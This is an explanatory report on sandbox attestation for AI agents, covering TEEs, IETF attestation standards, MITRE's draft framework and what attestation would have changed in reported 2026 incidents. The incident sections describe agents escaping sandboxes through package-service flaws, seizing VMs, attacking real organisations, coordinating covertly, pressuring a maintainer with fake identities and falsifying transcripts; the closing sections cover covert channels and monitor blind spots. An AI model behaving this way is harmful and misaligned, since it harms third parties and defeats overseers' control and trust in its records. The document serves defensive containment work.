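# Standardised sandbox attestation for AI agents

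## What sandbox attestation is and how it works

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools over many steps to take actions such as running commands, editing files or querying a database. Companies that operate agents usually confine them to a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks, credentials and tools an agent can use. Anyone outside the company normally has to trust its description of those limits. Sandbox attestation replaces part of that trust with evidence. The machine running the sandbox produces a signed statement about its own software and settings, and an outsider checks the statement before deciding, for example, whether to give the agent a password.

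The general technique, remote attestation, is much older than AI agents. Network operators use it to keep compromised laptops off their networks, and websites use it to check the devices people log in with. Applying it to agent sandboxes is new. Draft specifications exist, but as of October 2026 no standard appears to have been adopted.

### Where an agent runs

An agent system has three parts, which often run on three different machines. Model inference computes the model's next output from a prompt, typically on a provider's servers. The controlling software sends the prompt, reads the output and arranges for any requested tool to run. The resulting command executes in the tool environment.

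Inspect is an open-source framework for testing AI models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) explains that Inspect and the model's weights stay outside the sandbox, and that Inspect sends commands into it. For example, when the model sends a request to list the files in a folder, Inspect runs the listing command inside the sandbox and passes the output back to the model.

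According to the framework's documentation, AISI's *Sandboxing*, a tool's own code runs in the main process, and only work that the code explicitly sends to the sandbox runs there. Switching off the sandbox's network therefore doesn't stop a web-search tool, which connects from outside the sandbox. A signed statement that "the sandbox has no network access" could be accurate even if the agent can read web pages.

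METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs Inspect on its own platform and puts the trust boundary in the same place. In METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the controlling process is trusted, makes all the calls to the model and has open network access. The sandbox is untrusted and has no key to the model. Coding assistants often run the whole agent program inside the sandbox instead. But NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (2026) warns that hooks (scripts that fire on certain events) and the start-up code of tool servers often still run outside the sandbox. Anyone reading an attestation therefore has to check which of these places it covers.

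### Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

Sandboxes also differ in how hard they are to escape. This depends mostly on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which handles every program's requests for files, memory and network connections.

A container is a set of ordinary processes with a restricted view of files, other processes and the network, which the host machine's kernel enforces. It starts quickly and uses few resources. But all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a flaw in it can let code escape. METR's documentation describes plain containers as having "no kernel boundary". AISI tells users not to rely on giving the agent an unprivileged account inside the container, because a capable model may obtain full administrator rights there. In March 2026, AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers.

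A user-space kernel is a program that sits between sandboxed code and the host's kernel. gVisor, the best-known example, intercepts the code's requests and answers most of them itself, so the code rarely touches the host's kernel directly. This somewhat reduces speed and compatibility. Even people using a platform can find it hard to tell whether gVisor is running. On METR's platform, at the standard isolation level, a sandbox that the task leaves undefined gets gVisor. If the task defines the sandbox but doesn't name a runtime, the sandbox gets a plain container unless the operator has chosen otherwise. METR advises users to check the final generated configuration.

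A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines, before it reaches the host. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* shows that a coding agent in a microVM can build and run containers freely, because the container service it uses exists only inside the microVM. NVIDIA's red team recommends separating the kernels with a microVM or something similar, but doesn't list this as mandatory. Its mandatory controls are limits on network connections, on writing files outside the workspace and on changing configuration files.

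That ordering seems right for the ordinary case, since a strongly isolated sandbox can still leak data through an open network connection. The settings are also easy to get wrong. When Inspect generates its own Docker configuration, it turns networking off. A custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, so networking returns to Docker's default, which allows outbound internet access. AISI documents this clearly, but a user who forgets one line leaves the network open. Useful evidence about a sandbox therefore has to cover its settings as well as the type of isolation.

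### Measuring software and signing the result

Attestation relies on cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A hash therefore identifies a file more reliably than a name does. For example, Inspect's default sandbox uses an image (a packaged file system) labelled `python:3.12-bookworm`. The publisher can attach that label to a new image at any time, but a user who pins the image's hash always gets the same bytes. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of loaded code or configuration that a machine records so that changes can be detected.

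One hash is not enough, because whatever program computes it might itself be corrupt. Measured boot deals with this by having each program measure the next one before handing over control. The results go into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component beside or inside the processor. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, explain its central operation. Software cannot write a value directly into the relevant registers. It can only "extend" them:

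new value = hash(old value, followed by new measurement)

Suppose the register starts at zero. The firmware measures the bootloader and extends the register, and the bootloader then does the same for the kernel. The final value depends on both measurements and their order. A malicious kernel can add measurements once it is running, but it cannot remove its own measurement, because the register resets only when the machine powers down.

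The hardware then signs the hashes with a key that the operating system cannot reach. Without hardware support, a compromised operating system could send the hashes that the outsider hopes to see, and Thomas and colleagues regard reliable attestation as hopeless in that case. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the signing key, so an outsider who trusts the manufacturer can follow the certificates from the signature back to the manufacturer's own key. If someone extracts the signing key, as physical attacks on these chips aim to do, the signature is no longer reliable evidence.

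A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the processor protects and can attest. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both do this for an entire virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory so that the cloud company's hypervisor cannot read it. It also signs a report containing a hash of the machine's initial code and configuration. According to Bicakci (2026) in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the recipient checks that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the hash matches one the recipient already trusts, and that the report is fresh.

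A sandbox protects the outside world from the agent, while a TEE protects what is inside it from whoever runs the host. Running a sandbox in a TEE provides credible evidence of which sandbox started, but it does not make the agent behave any better. Thomas and colleagues point out that Linux in a TEE is just as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux anywhere else.

A launch-time hash describes the sandbox before the agent did anything, but an agent writes and runs new programs as part of its normal work. Some tools can take measurements after launch. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture hashes selected files whenever a program opens or executes them, and the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer re-examines the running kernel for signs of tampering. Thomas and colleagues combined both with a TPM on a message-filtering system and measured a slowdown of about 1.3%. However, that system ran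 a short, fixed list of programs, and their design depends on keeping the list short, so a general-purpose coding agent would be a harder case.

### The roles in an attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9334, defines seven roles. It is an informational document that sets out concepts but doesn't specify message formats. The right-hand column below shows who or what fills each role when a hospital's records service is deciding whether to admit a vendor's agent.

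| Role | Task | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The vendor's sandbox |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and signs an attestation result | A checking service that the hospital trusts |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The hospital's records service |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The processor's manufacturer |
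| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The vendor |
| Verifier owner | Sets the rules for judging evidence | The operator of the checking service |
| Relying party owner | Sets the rules for using results | The hospital's security staff |

The verifier is separate because evidence is complicated and varies from chip to chip. One draft listed in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise evidence. With a verifier, the hospital needs to trust one signing key and understand one kind of result.

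The fifth row deserves some suspicion because, if the vendor supplies the reference values for its own sandbox, a match shows the hospital only that the vendor is running the software it declared. Someone still has to assess separately whether that software is any good.

These parties can exchange messages in two main ways. In the passport model, the attester sends evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to as many relying parties as it likes. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier and waits for an answer. The passport model saves work when one agent deals with fifty hospitals, but the result can become outdated between uses. Birkholz and colleagues add that in the passport model a common format matters more for results than for evidence, because relying parties have to read the results.

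### The Entity Attestation Token

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), an IETF standards-track document published as RFC 9711, defines the format as a signed set of claims, each with a name and a value. An EAT is either a JSON Web Token, a text format common in web logins, or its compact binary equivalent. Either form can carry evidence from the attester or a result from the verifier.

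Several of the standard claims would suit a sandbox. `eat_nonce` holds a number that shows freshness and must have at least 64 bits of randomness. `measurements` contains what the machine measured, and `measres` gives the result of comparing each measurement with its reference value: success, failure, not run or absent. `dbgstat` describes the debugging facilities, which someone could use to inspect or alter the system, on a five-step scale from "enabled" to "disabled fully and permanently". `submods` nests one set of claims inside another, so that a virtual machine and the components in it can each have their own.

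None of these claims is mandatory, and software ignores claims it does not understand unless its application requires them. Two vendors could therefore send valid EATs with almost nothing in common. The standard addresses this with profiles, separate documents that specify which claims and algorithms a particular use requires. When the IESG, the IETF's steering group, approved the format, its notice listed code for several profiles, including ones for Arm's two security architectures and a scheme for enrolling new devices. None of RFC 9711's own claims describes which websites an agent may contact or which tools it may call, so agent sandboxes would need their own claims and profile.

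### A hospital decides whether to issue a credential

For example, a hospital might buy an agent that drafts discharge summaries and needs to read one ward's records. The vendor runs the controlling software and the tools in one virtual machine, inside a TEE in a commercial cloud. Model inference happens elsewhere, and this attestation does not cover it. The messages follow RFC 9334's background-check model.

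1. The agent's software asks the records service for a credential. The service begins from refusal: until it holds a satisfactory result, it treats the sandbox as non-compliant.
2. The records service asks the verifier for a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted, and sends it to the sandbox. Evidence that someone recorded last week will not contain it.
3. The sandbox assembles its evidence. The processor supplies the hash of the virtual machine's initial image. Software in that image, which the first hash already covers, adds a hash of the network policy. The evidence also includes the nonce, and a hardware-protected key signs it.
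4. The sandbox returns the evidence to the records service, which forwards it to the verifier without trying to interpret it.
5. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the processor's manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it issued a moment ago, and that both hashes match the reference values. It signs a result and sends it to the records service.
6. The records service checks the verifier's signature against a key it already stores, its trust anchor, and applies the hospital's own rules. If everything passes, it issues a credential that opens that ward's records for ten minutes.

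As an EAT, the content of the verifier's result might look like this:

```
{
  "eat_nonce": "q7Xc2LmP0vTz9KdA",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363900,
  "dbgstat": "disabled-since-boot",
  "measres": [["vendor-sandbox",
    [["vm-image", "success"], ["network-policy", "fail"]]]]
}
```

The two long numbers are times in seconds, and they show that the result is valid for five minutes. The image matches its reference value but the network policy does not, so the records service refuses the request. Someone at the vendor may have opened the sandbox to an extra website, or the vendor may have shipped a legitimate update and forgotten to send the verifier the new hash. The result looks the same in both cases, so a person has to find out which happened.

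Even a clean result has limits in time. The hospital can cap its age by requiring that

time of use − time the nonce arrived < limit

but the nonce proves only that the signing happened after the verifier created the nonce. The measurements inside may date from a boot three weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues also note that the attester's state can change immediately after it produces evidence, so a shorter limit narrows this gap without closing it. Nor do these six steps stop an attacker from passing the nonce to a healthy machine elsewhere and returning that machine's evidence as its own.

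### Attestation, authentication and logging

The records service has to know whose agent is calling as well as what the agent is running in. If the same vendor served a second hospital with an identical sandbox, that sandbox's measurements would match the first hospital's reference values and its evidence would pass. RFC 9334 gives the similar example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. Identifying the caller is called authentication, and it relies on different keys from attestation. According to Lundblade and colleagues, a user or an operator sets up authentication keys for a person or a service, while a manufacturer configures attestation keys for particular devices. Authentication is not enough by itself either, because a thief with the vendor's login key could log in from a machine with no sandbox.

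Neither check records what the agent does during its ten minutes. If it reads forty patients' files when it needed one, the evidence from step 3 will not show this. The hospital needs a log to record it, preferably one that the agent cannot edit. In some configurations, METR sends a sandbox's connections through a proxy outside the sandbox, which records each connection's host, port and number of bytes.

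An auditor who relies on a log also needs to know which program produced it. Bicakci's design for a funding agency that scores grant proposals with an AI model combines the log with evidence of that program's identity. For each proposal, the system produces a signed, timestamped bundle containing a hash of the original submission, a hash of the cleaned-up text given to the model, the measurement of the model and scoring rubric, and the output. A board hearing an applicant's appeal could then check that the approved model scored the unaltered proposal. Bicakci states that this would not show that the score was fair. In the hospital, a similar bundle could link each access to patient records to the sandbox that made it, but a doctor would still have to check the discharge summary.

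## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about the need

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed that agents had taken harmful actions on the real internet during tests of hacking ability. Testers usually switch off some of a model's safeguards in such tests to see what it can do. The reports are the best public evidence on whether sandbox attestation would have prevented real harm, and the answer depends on what went wrong in each incident.

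Anthropic and Meta intended their agents to run in closed environments, but somebody had left them open by mistake. OpenAI's environment was roughly as intended, but agents got out through a service OpenAI had approved. AISI had opened its environment to the internet on purpose. An attestation could have exposed the mistake at Anthropic and Meta, though only under conditions that are easy to overlook. At OpenAI and AISI, an accurate attestation could still have passed.

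### Environments left open by mistake

Anthropic used hacking exercises from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew this until Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own case. In six of those runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. One model read several hundred rows of a company's production data, and another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

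Meta told Reuters (2026) that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's model unintended internet access, and that the model had hacked another company. Irregular told NPR (2026) that the incident was of the same kind as Anthropic's.

Anthropic's servers could have refused to answer any agent whose sandbox did not present a satisfactory attestation, with Anthropic as the relying party and Irregular's environment as the attester. Whether this would have worked depends on who wrote the reference values. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies. If Irregular had taken the reference values from the environment it actually built, they would have included the open network, and the environment would have passed. It would have failed only if the reference values encoded what Anthropic intended, for example that no machine in the exercise has a route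 to the public internet.

Anthropic describes live internet access on the machines that Claude reached during the exercises and on at least one of the containers it worked in. The words "no machine" matter because an attestation that covered only the agent's own container could have shown no internet access while a neighbouring machine had it. A hash of the network policy has a similar weakness, because traffic may take a route that the policy doesn't govern.

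*Heimdall* (Chandrasekar and Actis, 2026) describes a sandbox that tries to deal with this. It repeatedly checks the routes and rules in force, and if it finds a mismatch, it stops the run and pages a person. Chandrasekar and Actis work for Straiker, which sells the product, so the paper is a description of a design rather than evidence that it works. But the automatic stop seems essential, because the models would have carried on if a mismatch had only gone into a report that nobody read.

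A much simpler check might have been enough, such as trying to open an outside web page from every machine in the exercise before each run. Anthropic's own remedy is similar. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation and, by default, to allow no outside connection except to the model. Its list of practices doesn't include signed evidence. A signature becomes useful when one company runs the check and another relies on it, as was the case here. Without one, Anthropic still has to take its partner's word that the check took place and passed.

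The open network only partly explains what the models did. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued anyway, while an internal research model stopped once it realised the same thing. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later assessment, it withdrew some of its claims about what the models believed and found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. It still concluded that none of the incidents would have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended, so the cases belong under configuration mistakes.

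That assessment also gives a good reason to use evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the malicious package because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. A network measurement made outside the agent's control would not have depended on that reasoning.

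### An approved service with unknown flaws

OpenAI's test sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal service that many sandboxes shared. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents first reached the internet on 8 July by using previously unknown flaws in this service. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

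METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in the package service. About 700 of them joined the attack.

An attestation could have truthfully stated that the sandboxes had no direct internet access and could install packages only through the internal service. By that description, the environment was as intended and an approved component failed. What happened in the weeks before the breach complicates that classification. The right-hand column below is an inference from OpenAI's account, since nobody was attesting the service at the time.

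| Date (2026) | State of the package service | What an attestation covering the service could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in it | Probably a match, because the approved software itself contained the flaw |
| 26 June to 5 July | Agents hold administrator rights and add their own accounts and plug-ins | A mismatch, if something measured the service while it was running |
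| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online and blocks the route to administrator rights | A match |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw | Probably a match |

For about nine days, the environment differed from the one OpenAI intended. Only repeated measurement of the shared service could have revealed this. Measuring the sandbox alone would not have, nor would hashing the service when it started.

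But OpenAI already had evidence during those nine days. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to agents that were using the package service to communicate and to move around the network, and the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised OpenAI's report as describing several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The same team could easily have dismissed a failed attestation too. Attestation would have been more likely to change the outcome if a failure had automatically cut off the agents' credentials.

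Attestation looks even less useful for the events after 6 July. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers, which would not have changed a hash recorded when that machine started.

Ordinary measurement would have helped with one part of the incident. Agents replaced a trusted container image in the service's cache with their own, keeping the trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement. If one had, the image's hash would not have matched the reference value. Pinning the hash would have given the same protection, so this part of the incident supports checking hashes but only weakly supports signing them and sending them to outsiders.

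The agents also researched ways to alter the records of their own behaviour. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. The system that collects evidence about a sandbox must therefore run where the agent cannot change it.

OpenAI concluded that checking security guarantees once is not enough, because production systems change quickly and people introduce gaps by accident. It moved all workloads in the affected research environment to microVMs and eventually removed the package service there, which agents could still have reached if OpenAI had only strengthened the isolation.

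### Internet access by design

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on two simulated networks. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines and deliberately gave them internet access, so they didn't need to escape to reach real systems. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and no attempt to break out of the sandbox.

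An attestation would have shown intact virtual machines and an open network, the setup AISI had chosen. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Putting a more capable model into a sandbox doesn't change the sandbox's measurements, so a test that was reasonable one year could become unsafe the next without any change in the attestation result.

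In a number of runs, an error in AISI's task prompt misled the agent into believing that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. An attestation of the sandbox would not normally cover this error, because it was in the text of the task. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

An outsider with stricter rules than AISI's could still have used an accurate attestation. Since August, Anthropic has asked outside testers of its less-guarded models to keep the network closed by default, and its servers could refuse a sandbox whose attestation showed an open network. For tests that need internet access, Anthropic plans to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its agreed scope. AISI would presumably have asked for such an exception, and safety would then have depended on monitoring. AISI's general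 security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. By then some of the activity had been going on for up to three days.

### How reliable the reports are

The organisations that ran the tests wrote most of this evidence, and their accounts have changed. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. Its first search had missed the relevant files. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity. Responding to the earlier disclosure, the office of US Rep. Casar had already sent a letter that complained about a three-month delay and expressed doubt that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

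Less is public about the Meta incident. According to Fortune (2026), the news site The Information reported it first, and Meta then confirmed the report. Meta declined to give NPR more details of what its model had done. Classing the case as a configuration mistake therefore relies on short statements from Meta and Irregular, with no technical report to check them against.

Outsiders have examined the OpenAI case more closely, but not the events that matter most for attestation. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report. The investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so the account of the altered package service and the June alert comes from OpenAI alone. The Decoder reports that METR wants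 independent investigations of root causes, which could take weeks or months. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access for an initial eight weeks.

The cases are also few and not independent. Irregular built the environments in Meta's case and in all four of Anthropic's, so five incidents may reflect a single contractor's set-up. Anthropic also found several sandbox misconfigurations in its internal evaluations, so the mistake doesn't seem limited to one company, though none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The cases don't show how often such incidents occur in ordinary commercial use, because hacking tests reward agents for finding ways around obstacles, and an agent that drafts discharge summaries for a hospital has much less reason to look for them.

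Nobody appears to have rerun any of these incidents with attestation in place, so the judgements above about what it would have changed are only inferences from the reports. The evidence for monitoring is slightly better. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. These are the developers' own tests, run after they knew what to look for.

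### Which sandbox ran, and whether it was good enough

Two companies drew nearly opposite lessons from the Hugging Face breach. OPAQUE (2026), which sells technology for running AI in protected hardware, cited the breach when it announced TRACE, a proposed common format for recording what an agent ran. OPAQUE argues that documented policies and sandbox configurations don't by themselves prove which controls stayed in force. Coder's chief executive, in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, thinks the real problem is that buyers can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Both companies sell related products, so each has a commercial interest in its view.

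OPAQUE's general point is correct, but the OpenAI incident is a poor example of it. The block on direct internet access was in place when OpenAI's agents got out, so attestation would have confirmed the block even though the sandbox had a serious flaw. The Anthropic incidents are a much better example, because the prompt described a closed network when the network was open. The nine days of unauthorised changes to the package service at OpenAI do support OPAQUE's point, but OpenAI published those details the day after OPAQUE's announcement.

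The Coder chief executive's view fits the breach better, because the important question was whether agents should have been able to reach that package service at all. But the article describes the failed component as a service running in the sandbox, while OpenAI says many sandboxes shared it. Someone who assessed one sandbox in isolation might have given it a good score and missed that agents could get out through the shared service. The claim that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

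Even when an attestation matches, someone has to judge, by testing, whether the sandbox is adequate for a particular agent and task, and test again when the agent improves. The match and the judgement are of little use separately. A hospital, for example, needs test results to know whether the sandbox is adequate, and a matching hash to know that the vendor still runs the sandbox that was tested.

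Attestation could make a sandbox's isolation easier to judge if it disclosed more than whether the sandbox matched an expected configuration. Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's environment from public disclosures and mostly could not, partly because they described it only as "highly isolated". A signed list of the services that agents could reach would have shown a sceptical outsider where to start looking for weaknesses, though it would not have revealed the unknown flaws in the package service.

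## What an attestation must say about a sandbox

A hospital that receives a valid attestation still has to know what it covers. The processor's report identifies the software that a virtual machine started with. It may leave out the limits that matter most for an agent, such as which addresses the agent can contact, which files it can change and which passwords it can read. Several draft specifications describe some of these limits, but they address different problems, and nobody appears to have combined them into one list of claims for agent sandboxes.

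### Limits that a TEE does not measure

Engineers designed TEEs for customers who don't trust the company that runs the hardware. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has published a detailed draft for this situation, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026). It lists four adversaries: the host's operator, another customer on the same hardware, an insider with valid credentials for deploying software, and an outside attacker. It doesn't list the software inside the TEE, although an insider or outsider may corrupt it. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) also covers threats to confidential computing, the practice of protecting data in a TEE while a program uses it. An agent sandbox, by contrast, mainly guards against the program running inside it.

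This difference affects where the limits should go. Suppose the hospital's vendor blocks websites with a firewall on the host machine. The firewall contains the agent well because the agent can't easily tamper with it. But it is outside the TEE, so the processor's hash doesn't cover it, and the vendor could remove it without changing the attestation. Many ordinary controls have this problem, including a cloud company's network rules and METR's logging proxy. Docker's agent sandboxes keep the agent's credentials in a proxy on the host, which is good practice, but a TEE's measurement wouldn't cover that proxy either.

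Spina and colleagues put the network filter inside the TEE instead. It runs as eBPF code (small programs that the Linux kernel runs on request), and a hostile host can't override it. An attestation can then cover the filter, but the filter shares a kernel with the agent. An agent that takes over this kernel can switch the filter off or feed it false information. This is a realistic worry, since two of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their containers in July.

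Red Hat (2026) tested OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, against a hidden instruction that told the agent to send its secrets to an attacker's server. OpenShell's network proxy refused the connection, and the secrets stayed in the sandbox. But Red Hat warns that the proxy, the file restrictions and the filter on system calls (a program's requests to the kernel) all depend on the kernel being intact. The test therefore supports using these controls against ordinary leaks, but provides little evidence about whether they would stop an agent that attacks the kernel first.

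### Covering the component that enforces a limit

One remedy is to attest the enforcing component as well as the sandbox. The vendor could move its firewall into a second, smaller virtual machine with its own TEE and send all the agent's traffic through this gateway. The hospital would then receive hashes of the sandbox and the gateway, along with the rules the gateway has loaded. An EAT can already nest sets of claims in this way.

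The hospital would still need evidence that the sandbox has no other route out. The host's hypervisor decides which network connections a virtual machine gets, so someone would have to attest the host's settings too. That gives up part of a TEE's appeal, which is that nobody has to trust the host. A second route does less harm if only the gateway holds the hospital's credential, because the agent can't use that route to fetch more records, although it could leak the ones it has already read.

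The other remedy is to run the monitor at a higher privilege level than the agent. AMD's SEV-SNP can divide a virtual machine into four privilege levels, from 0 (the highest) to 3. In Spina and colleagues' design, a service at level 0 can check an operating system at level 2 or 3. An agent that takes over the operating system doesn't automatically control level 0. However, the service appraises evidence and doesn't filter network traffic, so a vendor who wanted a network filter out of the agent's reach would have to build it separately.

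The draft also lets the appraising software run in a neighbouring container inside the same TEE. This is reasonable if the host is the threat, but a standard for agent sandboxes should exclude it because containers share a kernel.

In both arrangements the appraisal happens inside or next to the TEE, and outsiders receive only the signed verdict. Checking a kernel can involve gigabytes of memory, which would be impractical to send out every minute and might expose private data. But outsiders can't repeat the check. Spina and colleagues point out that a misconfigured appraiser could sign false passes, and they recommend including a hash of its configuration in the evidence. For agents the hash should be compulsory, because the configuration determines what counts as a pass.

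A hash of the firewall's rules is also of little use without evidence that an intact program is applying them on an intact kernel. Thomas and colleagues warn that a clever adversary can exploit attestations that cover only a few components. The evidence has to cover every layer from the hardware up to whatever enforces each limit.

### Platform, image and runtime evidence

MITRE's draft organises this evidence into three layers. The current version, 0.9.6, dates from May 2026. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, the public could comment on it until 31 August. MITRE wrote the draft with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary.

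| Layer | Main evidence | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Signed hardware report, boot measurements, minimum firmware version, debugging switched off | Pass or fail |
| Image | Hashes and signatures of container images, programs loaded at boot, a signed inventory of software components | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | State of the kernel, programs started since boot, outgoing connections, pattern of system calls | Pass, alert or fail |

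The platform layer would show the hospital that the sandbox is in a genuine TEE and that nobody has rolled its firmware back to a version with known flaws. It would also link the evidence to the network connection. If graphics processors run the model in their own TEEs, each one needs a separate report, and if any one fails, the whole machine fails.

The image layer compares the software with a list of approved files. Everything on the list must be present and unaltered, and no unlisted program may load. One of the list's two parts covers the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software. The platform's supplier sets the values in this part, and the customer can't override them. In the hospital case, the agent's vendor couldn't approve a weakened kernel for itself unless it also supplied the platform.

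Runtime evidence comes in every 60 seconds by default. To check the kernel, the monitor hashes the system call table and the interrupt table, compares the hashes with their values from boot, and checks the loaded kernel modules against a list. To check ordinary programs, it compares each newly started program and each outgoing connection with an allowlist, and the pattern of system calls with a baseline.

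Fixed rules then combine the verdicts. If any active layer fails, the whole machine fails and the relying party withdraws its trust. An alert without a fail triggers a warning, but the machine keeps its access. Spina and colleagues recommend releasing encryption keys only after a pass and revoking them after a fail, which leaves the workload able to do little. They also recommend replacing a failed machine rather than repairing it. Automatically cutting off a failed machine might have helped at OpenAI.

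The alert verdict lets operators run the monitor in a "learn mode" while they establish what behaviour is normal. A vendor could leave a sandbox in that mode for months, and a connection to a forbidden website would then produce a warning. The draft leaves the handling of credentials for a machine under alert to each deployment. The hospital should probably refuse to issue credentials to any sandbox in learn mode.

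"Pass" can also mean very different things, because an operator may switch on only the platform layer, or only the first two layers, and inactive layers don't count against the overall verdict. A sandbox with an open network could therefore pass based on its hardware. Implementations have to disclose which layers are active, and a relying party has to read that disclosure before the verdict.

A harder problem for containment is that, under the draft, the application's operator writes the runtime rules, including the network allowlist. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the operator's application. But in the hospital case the operator is the vendor, whose word the hospital is trying not to rely on. The same problem arises when a vendor supplies its own reference values.

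The draft gives outsiders little help in judging a sandbox. Of the four kinds of attestation reader it describes, the hospital looks most like the "end user", who is about to send sensitive data to someone else's service. End users can see evidence that the hardware is genuine and, optionally, a summary of the workload's identity and current status. The container hashes and detailed runtime evidence go to the application's operator. To judge the sandbox, the hospital would need to see the allowlist or supply it.

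### MITRE's controls for AI

Seven further controls in the image and runtime layers cover AI systems. Model weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes and would take too long to hash at start-up, so the draft uses authenticated encryption, which makes decryption fail if the file has been altered. A signature identifies the model's publisher, and a hash covers the guardrail files, such as system prompts, filter rules and safety policies. A signed list names the databases and documents that the model may consult, and the network filter checks connections against this list while the system runs. The remaining two controls are a profile of the inference software's normal behaviour and a connection point for outside tools that detect drift in a model's outputs. Spina and colleagues haven't yet defined the format for drift.

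The guardrail hash and the list of data sources would help the hospital. The control on weights wouldn't apply to its sandbox, because the model runs elsewhere. None of the seven controls covers which tools an agent may call or whether it can read its own credentials. The draft mentions agents mainly as future work, with a plan to define requirements for agents that run in TEEs and communicate with each other.

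Spina and colleagues acknowledge that hashing may miss some code, because AI software often uses languages such as Python, which load or generate code as they run. They suggest also monitoring the software's behaviour, which for a coding agent would have to cover most of its work.

Behavioural monitoring can't detect an attacker who stays within the allowed profile. An agent that drafts discharge summaries could have a narrow profile, with a few programs and two or three network addresses. A general coding agent has to start shells, compile programs and download packages, so its monitor would have to allow the unexpected shells and new programs that monitoring is meant to detect.

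It would also miss covert channels inside permitted connections. An agent can hide data in the names it looks up through DNS (the internet's address book), in ordinary-looking requests or in the timing of its traffic. More simply, the hospital's agent could send the model provider more patient data than it needs to. It must send patients' details there to do its job, so a filter that checks only the destination can't distinguish a necessary request from an excessive one.

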